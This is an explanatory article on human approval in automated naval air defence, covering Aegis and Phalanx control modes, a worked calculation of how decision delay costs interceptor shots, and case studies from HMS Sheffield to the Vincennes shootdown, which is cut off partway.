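# Human-machine combat teaming in naval warfare: what a human in the loop adds and what it costs in decision speed

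## How a warship decides to fire, and where people sit in that process

Human-machine teaming in naval warfare is the sharing of combat tasks between sailors and automated systems. For decades, warships have carried radars that follow aircraft without an operator's help, computers that match missiles to targets, and guns that can open fire by themselves. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces US weapons with some autonomous function back eight decades, citing examples such as the Bat, a radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb used in combat in 1945. Navies nonetheless hold people responsible for the use of force, and officers and analysts disagree about whether the person who approves a shot gives a fleet an advantage or slows it down.

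In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) apply the term both to people operating alongside semi-autonomous vehicles and to people working with software that has no physical form. On a warship, the software might rank incoming threats and recommend a weapon, and an officer would accept or reject the advice. The vehicles might be uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) that carry sensors or missiles ahead of a destroyer. Discussion tends to focus on the vehicles, but Nurkin and Siegel point out that the overwhelming majority of interactions are with algorithms. The difference affects decision speed. An officer reading a display needs time to read and judge the advice, while an officer supervising distant boats also depends on a radio link and has to divide attention among them.

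### One contact, from radar return to missile

The crew develops the decision to fire in the combat information centre, the room where it combines sensor data and controls the ship's weapons. An undated information sheet in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* series, written for older equipment, lists the centre's work as gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and passing on information. This information comes from radar, sonar, intercepted radio and radar emissions, lookouts, intelligence reports and identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft and ships answer with a coded reply. In *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, Scharre (2018) reports that Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS *Ramage*, put the watch at ten or twelve people.

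Suppose such a destroyer is sailing through a tense strait and an object in the air turns towards it. The crew and the ship's computers work through the engagement sequence, the steps from detecting an object to firing at it and checking the result. A Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, groups these steps under detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapon pairing, and engagement and its assessment. This section describes them in more detail.

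Detection is largely automatic on a ship with Aegis, the combat system used on US cruisers and destroyers and by several allied navies. Its main radar searches, tracks and guides missiles at the same time, and it can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The computer joins successive radar returns into a track, a continuous record of an object's position, altitude, speed and heading. On the watch team that the training sheet describes, a tracking supervisor is responsible for the accuracy of these tracks and oversees the operators who follow air and surface contacts.

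Identification is harder because motion alone does not establish what an object is. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, describes how Aegis sorts each track by position, movement, category and IFF response. A fast, low track with no reply looks like a missile, while a track with a valid military reply looks like a friendly aircraft. A missing reply proves little by itself because a transponder can fail. An identification operator tries to establish what the track is, and the electronic warfare team listens for hostile radar emissions, which its supervisor must report at once.

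The tactical action officer, who fights the ship on the captain's behalf, then judges the threat. According to the training sheet, this is the main evaluation made in the centre. Software can rank tracks by speed, range and how close they will pass, but radar does not measure whether an approaching pilot intends to attack. If the officer considers the track dangerous, the crew or the computer pairs it with a weapon and calculates a firing solution, the data a missile needs to reach its target. A weapons coordinator passes the engagement orders to the missile or gun teams.

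The captain or the tactical action officer authorises firing, and a sailor presses the button. The captain appoints the tactical action officer in writing and usually gives that officer the power to release weapons. After launch, the radar follows both missile and target while the team assesses whether the threat has gone or needs another shot. In a carrier group, one warship acts as air defence commander. TWZ's *Older Destroyers Taking On Navy Air Defense Commander Role As Cruisers Disappear* describes that ship as tracking everything in the sky around the group and directing the response with any of the group's air defences.

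Aegis can run this sequence from detection to missile launch with no human action. Montgomery stresses that the US Navy chooses not to use it that way, and instead has the sequence stop just before the engagement for a person to authorise it.

### What happens if the person does nothing

Writers on automated weapons describe the human role by its relation to the loop of sensing, deciding and firing. The easiest way to tell these roles apart is to consider what happens if the operator does nothing.

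With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves that engagement. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon can also fire by itself, but nobody can intervene after it is activated.

Not everyone uses these terms this way. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe a human in the loop as someone with complete control to start or stop the automation, and a human on the loop as someone who controls only its planning. By that definition, a sailor with a working stop button might count as in the loop, whereas most authors would say the same sailor is on it. Cowen and Williams also borrow two terms from automation design that avoid this confusion. Under management by consent, the machine acts only if a person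 approves, and under management by exception, it acts unless a person objects.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Montgomery quotes in the 2012 version, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a supervisor can override it. On-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons therefore fall into the same category. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although it is commonly believed to.

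### Aegis, Phalanx and the sea mine

A ship can have more than one of these arrangements, and Aegis alone has two. *Army of None* describes four settings for weapons engagements.

| Aegis setting | What the software does | What a person must do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies the radar track | Direct the engagement and order the shot | No shot (in the loop) |
| Semi-Auto | Generates part of the firing solution | Complete the engagement and decide to fire | No shot (in the loop) |
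| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire | No shot (in the loop) |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets preset conditions | Nothing, though the crew can intervene | The ship fires (on the loop) |

The preset conditions come from doctrine statements, the Navy's term for if-then rules that the crew enters into Command and Decision, the central computer of Aegis. An invented example is "if a track is in the air, inbound, above a certain speed, inside a certain range and sending no friendly reply, then engage it." Because each rule has its own conditions, a captain can use different settings for different threats, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles that give less warning.

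Much human judgement therefore goes into the rules long before any contact appears. Galluch told Scharre that a board of the ship's officers and senior sailors begins drafting them months before a deployment, based on the mission and the weapons the ship expects to face. The captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules against local traffic, with the weapons disabled, to see whether anything ordinary would trigger a launch. Some rules are for situations with time to look at each contact. Others are for saturation, when more missiles arrive than the watch can handle one by one, and Galluch grouped those so that a single button would activate them all. Only the captain may activate the rules, or the tactical action officer if the captain has delegated that power in writing.

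The crew also has a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch. While it is set to red, no current reaches the launchers, whatever command the software has sent. Scharre watched Galluch's team demonstrate the settings in a simulator. In manual, the crew went from target to launch in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missiles launched within a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, the tactical action officer turned the key to green only after the simulated threat had appeared, and turned it back to red as soon as the missile was away. In another run, the crew destroyed its own missile in flight.

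The key complicates the table because its position determines whether a ship in Auto-Special has a human in the loop or on it. The human is in the loop when the key is at red, since nothing launches unless the officer acts, and on the loop when it is at green. For this reason, Montgomery interprets the fleet's normal practice as in the loop. The operators she interviewed gave two explanations for the practice: they regarded the decision to kill as the captain's own, and they did not trust Aegis to fire by itself, partly because they could not always foresee how the rules would interact and partly because radar near a coast can show contacts that do not exist. Scharre's account also points to a human in the loop, though it rests on one demonstration by a practised crew against single targets. It does not show what a crew would do with the key in a mass attack, which is the case Auto-Special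 is meant for.

Phalanx is closer to fully automatic. It is a rapid-fire 20 mm gun on a mount with its own search and tracking radars. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a text for fire-control sailors, describes it as the final defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's other weapons. The search radar detects a closing object, and a computer compares its speed and course with preset limits. If the object is within those limits, the tracking radar locks on and the gun fires. The radar then tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds so that the computer can correct the aim until the rounds hit the target. The mount can do all this without the rest of the combat system.

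In manual mode, an operator must fire Phalanx, which puts the human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires by itself unless a sailor at a control panel orders it to hold, which puts the human on the loop. The gun's short range leaves that sailor very little time to intervene, and how much the sailor can do also depends on the panel and what it displays. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that cites both Phalanx and Aegis, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service, so poor oversight should be blamed on the design before the operator.

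Larger ships without Aegis, including US aircraft carriers, can connect such weapons through the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines reports from several sensors into one track and ranks the threats. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, another training text, the system then either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons and launches decoys itself. Switching to automatic mode moves the person from in the loop to on the loop but doesn't change the sensors or the calculations.

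The sea mine is the oldest and by far the simplest example of a weapon with a human out of the loop. A modern influence mine lies on the seabed or floats on a tether and senses the magnetic field, noise or pressure of a passing hull. People choose where to lay it, what kind of signature should set it off and sometimes how many ships it should let pass first. Once an ordinary mine is armed, it explodes under whatever matches its settings, and nobody can call it off if the ship turns out to be neutral or the war has ended. Some mines can be controlled remotely, and those belong with the other categories. Navies have accepted weapons that attack without a person approving each attack for well over a century, and mines are subject to their own legal limits.

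### Delay in one engagement, tempo across a battle

Arguments about speed often confuse decision delay with tempo. Decision delay is the number of seconds between getting a usable track on a target and giving the order to fire. In the engagement above, it includes identification, threat judgement, weapon assignment and authorisation, and computers, rather than people, take up some of that time. Tempo is how fast a force repeats the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting over a battle or campaign.

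A destroyer may answer an incoming missile within seconds while its fleet needs half a day to find the enemy's ships, agree on a target and move into range. Taking the sailor out of the destroyer's missile defence might save the ship, but it would not shorten the fleet's search for the enemy.

Much of the thinking about tempo goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and strategist. He described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Orienting means interpreting what one has observed, based on experience and expectation. Boyd argued that a side that completes the cycle faster can leave its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

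People who want to delegate more to machines argue that human approval limits the speed of this whole cycle, because a better radar or a faster computer helps little if every shot still waits for an officer. Montgomery applies this argument to ship defence, saying that policy-makers have assumed crews have more time than supersonic missiles now allow, and have overrated human judgement relative to machines. People who want to keep the approval step reply that human judgement prevents errors whose harm would outweigh the time saved, such as firing a missile at an airliner or a friendly aircraft, or firing the first shot in a crisis that neither government wanted to become a war. They add that software can fail suddenly in conditions its designers did not foresee. Cowen and Williams, who take the threat of hypersonic weapons seriously, still warn of cascading failures if nobody is in a position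 to intervene. Galluch, who had to choose the settings on his own ship, told Scharre that he wanted a person in the loop as much as possible, but that at some point the crew can no longer keep up.

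## How many seconds a human decision costs in missile defence

Whether a crew can keep up depends mainly on how far away the ship first detects the missile. Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, known as sea-skimming, so that the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar for most of the flight. An officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a shot uses about two-thirds of the warning time if a fast missile appears at 25 km, but about a sixth if it appears at 100 km.

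A short calculation converts this delay into missed shots and added risk. All its inputs are illustrative and do not describe a particular ship, missile or interceptor.

### How far away a radar can detect a sea-skimmer

The distance at which a missile comes over the radar's horizon is approximately

d ≈ 4.12(√h_radar + √h_target)

where d is in kilometres and the heights of the radar and the missile are in metres. The formula adds the distance from the radar to the horizon to the distance from the horizon to the missile. For a straight line of sight the constant would be 3.57. It rises to 4.12 because the lower atmosphere normally bends radar waves slightly downwards, which lets them reach a little beyond the visible horizon.

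A radar 16 m above the sea can detect a missile flying at 4 m from about 24.7 km away, or 4.12 × (√16 + √4). A missile at 290 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 85 seconds. One at 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, covers it in 29 seconds.

A taller mast helps modestly, because the range grows only with the square root of the height. Doubling the radar's height to 32 m extends the horizon to 31.5 km, which adds 8 seconds of warning against the fast missile. A radar on an aircraft at 500 m could detect the same sea-skimmer at about 100 km, nearly two minutes before impact.

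### From seconds of delay to intercept range

Suppose the ship has a usable track as soon as the missile crosses the horizon, and the order to fire comes τ seconds later. In that time a missile with speed v flies vτ, so it is now d − vτ from the ship. An interceptor leaves the ship at speed u. The two approach each other at u + v and meet after (d − vτ)/(u + v) seconds. Multiplying that time by the interceptor's speed gives the distance from the ship at which they meet:

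r = u(d − vτ)/(u + v)

If the interceptor flies at 900 m/s, it meets the slow missile 17.6 km from the ship after a 5-second delay and 14.3 km away after a 20-second delay. The fast missile covers 17 km in 20 seconds, and the same increase in delay cuts its intercept range from 10.5 km to 4.0 km. Each second of delay brings the first intercept about 220 m closer to the ship against the slow missile and about 440 m closer against the fast one.

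The intercept range matters because the first shot may miss. If the crew waits to see the result before firing again, the missile is at r when the next delay begins. Putting r in place of d and repeating the calculation gives the second intercept, then the third, until the next one would fall inside the interceptor's minimum range, taken here as 1.5 km. When the delay is the same for every shot, the repeated steps reduce to

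rₙ = kⁿ(d + uτ) − uτ, where k = u/(u + v)

Here rₙ is the range of the nth intercept. Each shot adds another factor of k, so the number of shots grows slowly as detection range increases. Quadrupling the detection range from about 25 km to 100 km only doubles the number of shots at the fast missile, from two to four.

The example assumes that each shot independently has a 0.7 chance of success, so the missile has a 0.3ⁿ chance of surviving n shots. It compares automatic firing, represented by a 5-second delay for every shot, with a human delay of 20 seconds for the first shot and 10 for each later one. The 20-second delay is consistent with the Semi-Auto run that Galluch's team demonstrated in the simulator.

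| Missile and detection range | Delay before each shot | Intercepts, km from the ship | Shots | Chance the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 24.7 km | 5 s | 17.6, 12.2, 8.1, 5.1, 2.7 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Slow, 24.7 km | 20 s, then 10 s | 14.3, 8.6, 4.3 | 3 | 2.7% |
| Fast, 24.7 km | 5 s | 10.5, 3.2 | 2 | 9% |
| Fast, 24.7 km | 20 s, then 10 s | 4.0 | 1 | 30% |
| Fast, 100 km | 5 s | 49.2, 23.1, 9.7, 2.8 | 4 | 0.8% |
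| Fast, 100 km | 20 s, then 10 s | 42.7, 17.6, 4.7 | 3 | 2.7% |

The number of shots lost to human approval is a poor guide to the added risk of a hit. Against the slow missile, approval takes away two shots, yet the ship still stops the missile more than 97 times in 100. Against the fast missile, approval takes away only one shot, but the chance of a hit rises by 21 percentage points. When detection comes at 100 km, approval also takes away one shot, but the chance of a hit rises by about 2 points because three shots remain.

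The calculation also gives a deadline for the order to fire. Against the fast sea-skimmer, an order that comes more than about 26 seconds after detection is too late for any shot. The deadline is about 78 seconds for the slow missile, and close to two minutes for the fast one if the ship has 100 km of warning. The effect of waiting for a human decision therefore depends on warning time, and the same delay may make little difference in one engagement but leave no time to fire in another.

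The effect of the delay also depends on what the officer has to approve. Suppose the first order still takes 20 seconds but covers any follow-up shots, which the software then fires with 5-second delays. The ship can again fire all five shots at the slow missile. It still gets only one shot at the fast missile, which is too close by the time the first interceptor misses. To allow a second shot, the officer would have to give the order within about 12 seconds. Cowen and Williams make a similar distinction based on the time available. They recommend that designers require a person's active consent, partly to keep operators from accepting the machine's advice uncritically, but they make an exception when almost no time is available.

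In the table, gaining 100 km of warning helps more than removing the officer. A ship that keeps human approval and gains this warning lets the fast missile through 2.7% of the time, compared with 9% for an automatic ship that has only its own radar. If the missile is skimming the sea, however, the first intercept would take place at 43 km, far below the ship's horizon, so the ship would need an interceptor that could find its target by itself or take guidance from the aircraft.

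### What the example leaves out

The most serious omission in the single-missile example is a mass attack, where the case for automation is stronger. Suppose several fast missiles cross the horizon together and one officer approves the shots in turn, the first after 20 seconds and the next after 30. The second approval misses the 26-second deadline, so the ship fires at only one missile. Software that took 5 seconds per missile could fire once at each of five, provided the ship could guide that many interceptors. A single approval for the whole group would remove the queue, but the officer would no longer judge each contact separately.

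The human-controlled ship has only one opportunity to fire at the fast missile, but if it fires two interceptors at once, its chance of being hit falls from 30% to 9%, the same as for the automatic ship firing two single shots. It uses two interceptors every time, whereas the automatic ship uses 1.3 on average because it fires a second only when the first misses. The automatic ship could also fire pairs, which would reduce its chance of being hit to below 1%.

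The attacker's decoys waste interceptors and the officer's attention. If the last interceptor misses, the ship's own decoys may still draw the missile away, or a gun such as Phalanx may destroy it within 1.5 km.

Other assumptions make the defence look better than it would be. A radar needs time to turn the first faint returns into a usable track, particularly among reflections from waves. A real interceptor starts from rest and may have to turn towards its target, and this delay matters most at short range. Misses may share a cause, such as jamming or a poor track, which would make a second shot less useful than calculated. The 0.7 chance that each interceptor hits is also a guess. With a chance of 0.9, human approval would raise the fast missile's chance of getting through from 1% to 10%, and with 0.5 it would raise it from 25% to 50%.

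### HMS Sheffield, 1982

A real attack can succeed before anyone on the ship reaches the decision timed in the example. On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine aircraft hit the British destroyer HMS *Sheffield* with an Exocet missile, and 20 of her crew died. The Exocet is a sea-skimmer much like the slow missile in the example.

John Spellar, a defence minister, gave an official timeline in a written answer to the British Parliament (Hansard, 2000). About 13 minutes before impact, the aircraft carrier HMS *Invincible* detected a contact about 180 miles away that could have been the Argentine aircraft. The force had seen many false radar contacts in the previous few days and dismissed this one as another. About six minutes before impact, *Sheffield*'s sister ship *Glasgow* picked up the attacking aircraft's radar and warned the force. According to Spellar, detection and assessment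 took little time, and *Sheffield* had five minutes' warning.

Five minutes is fifteen times the 20-second delay in the example. At 290 m/s, a missile would fly 87 km in that time. That is farther than the Exocet's maximum range, which a US assessment from May 1982, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, put at about 42 miles. *Glasgow*'s warning therefore probably came before the launch.

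*Sheffield*'s crew did not use the time because the people who should have acted were elsewhere. According to the UK Defence Journal, which draws on the Royal Navy's Board of Inquiry, neither the captain nor the executive officer (his second-in-command) was in the operations room (combat information centre). The anti-air warfare officer was having coffee in the wardroom. His assistant had gone to the toilet, according to a *Guardian* summary of the inquiry reproduced on the naval blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. According to the same summary, a transmission to another vessel had blanked out the radar that could have detected the aircraft.

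The Board believed that with quick and correct reactions by the crew "it might have been possible to frustrate the attack". The US analysts were less hopeful. They doubted that *Sheffield*'s sensors could have detected the missile in that weather and sea state, and her Sea Dart interceptors could not reach an aircraft that stayed more than 20 nautical miles away. Both judgements may be right, because a crew can turn the ship and launch decoys on a warning alone, without a track to shoot at.

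*Sheffield* lacked the track that automatic firing would have needed. The most damaging human judgement came earlier, when the force dismissed a contact on *Invincible*'s radar and lost about seven minutes of warning. That was an error of identification, which faster approval to fire would not have corrected.

### USS Stark, 1987

Two Exocet missiles from an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987 and killed 37 sailors. The United States regarded Iraq, which was at war with Iran, as close to an ally. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation. His report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with the opinions blacked out, reconstructs the attack minute by minute, though the times are approximate.

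| Local time | What happened | Minutes to first hit |
|---|---|---|
| 21:03 | With the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, an operator asks to send a radio warning. The tactical action officer answers, "No, wait." | 6 |
| 21:05 | The Mirage turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles. Nobody in the combat information centre notices. | 4 |
| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first missile. The officer notices the turn, sends for the captain and orders radio warnings. | 2 |
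| 21:08 | The pilot fires the second missile. The operator makes two radio calls, and a sailor goes to arm the decoy launchers. | 1 |
| 21:09 | A lookout reports an incoming missile, but the report does not reach the officer. The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later. | 0 |

*Stark* fired no weapons. A human decision delayed her defence by minutes, but the delay had little to do with approving a shot. The officer expected the aircraft to fly past, which was reasonable on most evenings. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an analysis of the Navy and congressional inquiries, counts 330 similar Iraqi missions in the previous nine months and describes Iraqi aircraft flying over US warships every day. But those missions had struck 40 ships, and the Navy had briefed *Stark* on the danger of an indiscriminate attack. Her rules of engagement already allowed the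 captain to act against an imminent threat before the ship was hit.

The crew was also poorly equipped to notice the change. The automatic system for detecting and tracking aircraft was out of order, so sailors tracked the Mirage by hand. The technician who operated Phalanx and a fire-control radar had left the room, and the weapons control position was unstaffed. When the officer sent an ensign to fill it, the ensign first had to ask the executive officer to get out of the chair. The operator of the equipment that detects hostile radar signals had turned off its audible missile alarm because, he later said, it went off too easily. Repeated false alarms had misled *Sheffield*'s force in a similar way five years earlier.

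Phalanx was in stand-by throughout the attack, in neither automatic nor manual mode. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that his crew normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile low-flying aircraft (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). That is a sound reason to keep a person in the loop, especially in a busy gulf, but it does not explain why nobody took the gun out of stand-by as the Mirage approached.

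It is uncertain whether automatic mode would have saved the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute's analysis suggests that the Phalanx gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had switched it to automatic and turned the ship side-on. The missiles came from near the edge of the gun's firing arc and may have flown along its blind zone, so changing the mode without turning the ship might have achieved nothing. The crew had also let the gun's routine calibration firing lapse, though the analysis found no evidence that the gun was out of action. *Stark*'s larger Standard missiles could have engaged the aircraft but not the Exocets, so the ship could not have taken the five shots in the worked example.

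Sharp took a firmer view of the ship as a whole. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes his conclusion that the combat system, if properly used, could have defended her before she took the first hit. Another crew's actions partly support him. Three days earlier, a Mirage had approached the destroyer USS *Coontz*. Her crew asked it to identify itself at 39 miles, and while they waited for a reply they turned the ship to bring her weapons to bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The crew kept the decision to fire throughout. The incident shows that a watch team could get ready in time, but because the pilot never turned towards *Coontz*, it doesn't show whether the team would have defeated an Exocet.

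### USS Gravely and the Red Sea

On 30 January 2024, a missile fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Navy Times, 2024) cites a senior defence official who confirmed the distance. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of one type of Houthi cruise missile at around 1,100 km/h. If the missile fired at *Gravely* flew at a similar speed, it was about six seconds from impact.

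Six seconds is too short for a person to identify a contact and weigh what to do, so at that distance the defence must be automatic or already under way. It is harder to explain why the missile got so close to an Aegis ship, since US destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At 306 m/s, a missile eight miles out takes more than 40 seconds to arrive.

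A slow decision may not be the reason the crew used Phalanx. The official declined to explain why they used it, and the Navy Times account gives no sequence of events. Jan van Tol, a retired warship captain at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, suggested that the missile may have flown so low that the ship detected it late, or that the crew may have fired a medium-range missile or the five-inch gun and missed.

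The worked example gives some support to van Tol. If *Gravely*'s radar had picked up a missile of that speed at 24.7 km, the crew would have had to wait about 74 seconds to lose every interceptor shot, far longer than the human delay in the example. Much later detection, or one or two failed early shots, could produce the same result with a prompt crew. A long hesitation is still possible. It is also unclear from the accounts whether Phalanx was in automatic or manual mode, so it may not have fired the last shot on its own.

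The wider Red Sea campaign was a limited test of how fast people can make decisions. Van Tol noted that the weapons did not seem to be very high-performance, and Navy Times found from official statements that most intercepts involved one or two targets at a time. The day after *Gravely*'s close call, the destroyer USS *Carney* shot down an anti-ship ballistic missile and three drones in the Gulf of Aden. Van Tol thought it remained to be seen how crews and systems would handle more complex salvos, where the queue for one officer's approval would begin to matter.

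### The 2026 war with Iran

Iran has since attacked US warships with larger mixtures of weapons. On 4 May 2026, it fired missiles and drones at the destroyers USS *Truxtun* and USS *Mason* in the Strait of Hormuz and sent small boats to interfere with them. Neither ship was hit, but The Maritime Executive's *Iran Attacked Two US Navy Destroyers During First Day of "Project Freedom"* (2026) reports that other air defences were also on hand to engage the incoming weapons. Three days later, Iran launched a similar attack on both ships and USS *Rafael Peralta*. Schuler's *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes US Central Command (CENTCOM) as saying that its forces intercepted the attacks and no US vessel was hit.

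Some ships faced repeated attacks over long deployments. USS *Spruance* destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*), and USS *Frank E. Petersen Jr.* fended off scores of missiles and drones (Hlad, 2026, *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*). These totals cover whole deployments and don't show how many weapons arrived at once. Four cruise missiles arriving together might overwhelm a human decision-maker, but they would put little pressure on one if they arrived on separate days.

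In September, Iran attacked a US warship with ballistic missiles twice in two days. CENTCOM's *U.S. Destroys 5 IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Another American Warship* (2026) states that the ship "successfully evaded" the attacks and that every Iranian attempt against a US Navy warship had failed. The ship could have evaded them by manoeuvring, using decoys or shooting the missiles down. A ballistic missile climbs high above the horizon, so a ship may detect it much farther away than a sea-skimming missile, though it usually arrives faster than either missile in the example.

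Iran disputes the American account. JNS's *US forces destroy five Iranian oil tankers after warship targeted* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed later that week to have damaged two US vessels, and that CENTCOM called reports of hits on two destroyers "completely false". Both governments have reasons to shape what they release. The American claim also covers only warships. A forum post titled *The US Navy Has a Problem* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report from December that at least 15 commercial ships under US protection had been hit while leaving the strait. This evidence is second-hand, but it is a reason not to judge the whole defence by the destroyers' survival.

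If CENTCOM's account is right, the war is evidence that crewed warships can survive repeated missile and drone attacks. It does not show that people approved the shots in time, because a destroyer may have used Auto-Special, the Aegis setting that fires without further approval, against some threats and a slower setting against others. To measure the human delay, an analyst would need the time of the first usable track, the time of the order to fire and the weapon's setting in each engagement. CENTCOM's statements give the outcomes but none of these details.

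## What people catch and what they miss: the Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns

Investigators of two mistaken shootdowns by US cruisers have released much of the kind of detail that is missing from CENTCOM's statements about Iran: what the sensors recorded, what the crew believed and when the captain decided to fire. USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter in 2024, both with a human in the loop. The crew of *Vincennes* misreported accurate data held by the ship's computers. On *Gettysburg*, neither the crew nor the computers had all the data they needed, because equipment was faulty. Automatic firing would therefore have affected the two cases differently.

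### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used, on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf to Dubai. About seven minutes later, two missiles from *Vincennes* hit it and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the cruiser's Aegis tapes, which recorded each track's position, altitude, speed and IFF replies, along with many of the buttons operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could therefore compare the crew's memories with the recorded data.

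*Vincennes* was already exchanging fire with Iranian small boats. One of her guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre. Her captain, Will Rogers, also had reasons to expect an air attack. After the attack on *Stark* the year before, the United States had told its captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In April, another US ship had fired at an Iranian fighter that ignored warnings and kept closing.

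| Time (GMT) | Range, nautical miles | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft, IFF mode III code 6760 | An operator labels the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft, same code | An operator reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Headquarters agrees that the ship may fire at 20 miles, after a warning |
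| 06:52 | 20 | 9,000 to 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire while the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft, 371 knots | Soon afterwards, a sailor begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 11 | about 12,400 ft, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

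Rogers learned of the aircraft about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. That is a long time by the standards of missile defence, and eleven times the 20-second delay in the earlier example. But he gave most of his attention to the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. General George Crist, the regional commander who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers also chose to wait when the aircraft reached 20 miles, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The wait gave his crew more than a minute to find their mistake, but they missed it and made a second one.

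The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 because of an IFF reply. Civil and military aircraft both answer in mode III, but only military aircraft answer in mode II, and US intelligence had linked the mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. The sailor responsible for identification selected Flight 655 as it left the runway, which pointed his IFF display at Bandar Abbas. The display did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day let signals travel unusually far. The central Aegis computer never attached the reply to Flight 655, but the sailor announced it on a voice circuit and a colleague labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen.

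The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. From about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator told the team that the aircraft was losing altitude and gaining speed, while the system recorded a steady climb. The large screens could not show altitude, so Rogers relied on what he heard. His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on a console in front of him but did not check it. Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator was so sure he was tracking an F-14 that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered the simpler possibilities that the coordinator had confused range with altitude or that his listeners had mistaken falling ranges for falling altitudes.

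The timeline suggests that an operator may also have read the wrong aircraft's figures. Flight 655's track number changed early in the engagement, and a British warship later attached the old number to a US strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. A *Vincennes* operator called up the old number for five seconds, and the system showed a speed of 448 knots. The crew later reported that Flight 655 had been flying at 445 knots, though Aegis had recorded no more than about 385. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up in the data link itself, but nobody established that an operator made this mistake.

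Several sailors then reinforced the error by recalling an altitude of 7,800 feet. Flight 655 was at that height about half a minute after the missiles hit it, as it fell. The ship's after-action report repeated the figure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor. The tapes showed that it was climbing inside the corridor.

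Two people on *Vincennes* came close to identifying the aircraft as an airliner. A sailor checked the airline schedule but found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness in the room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and Flight 655's departure 27 minutes behind schedule. An officer who saw the aircraft slowly climbing stood up and told Rogers that it might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the timeline records no further check.

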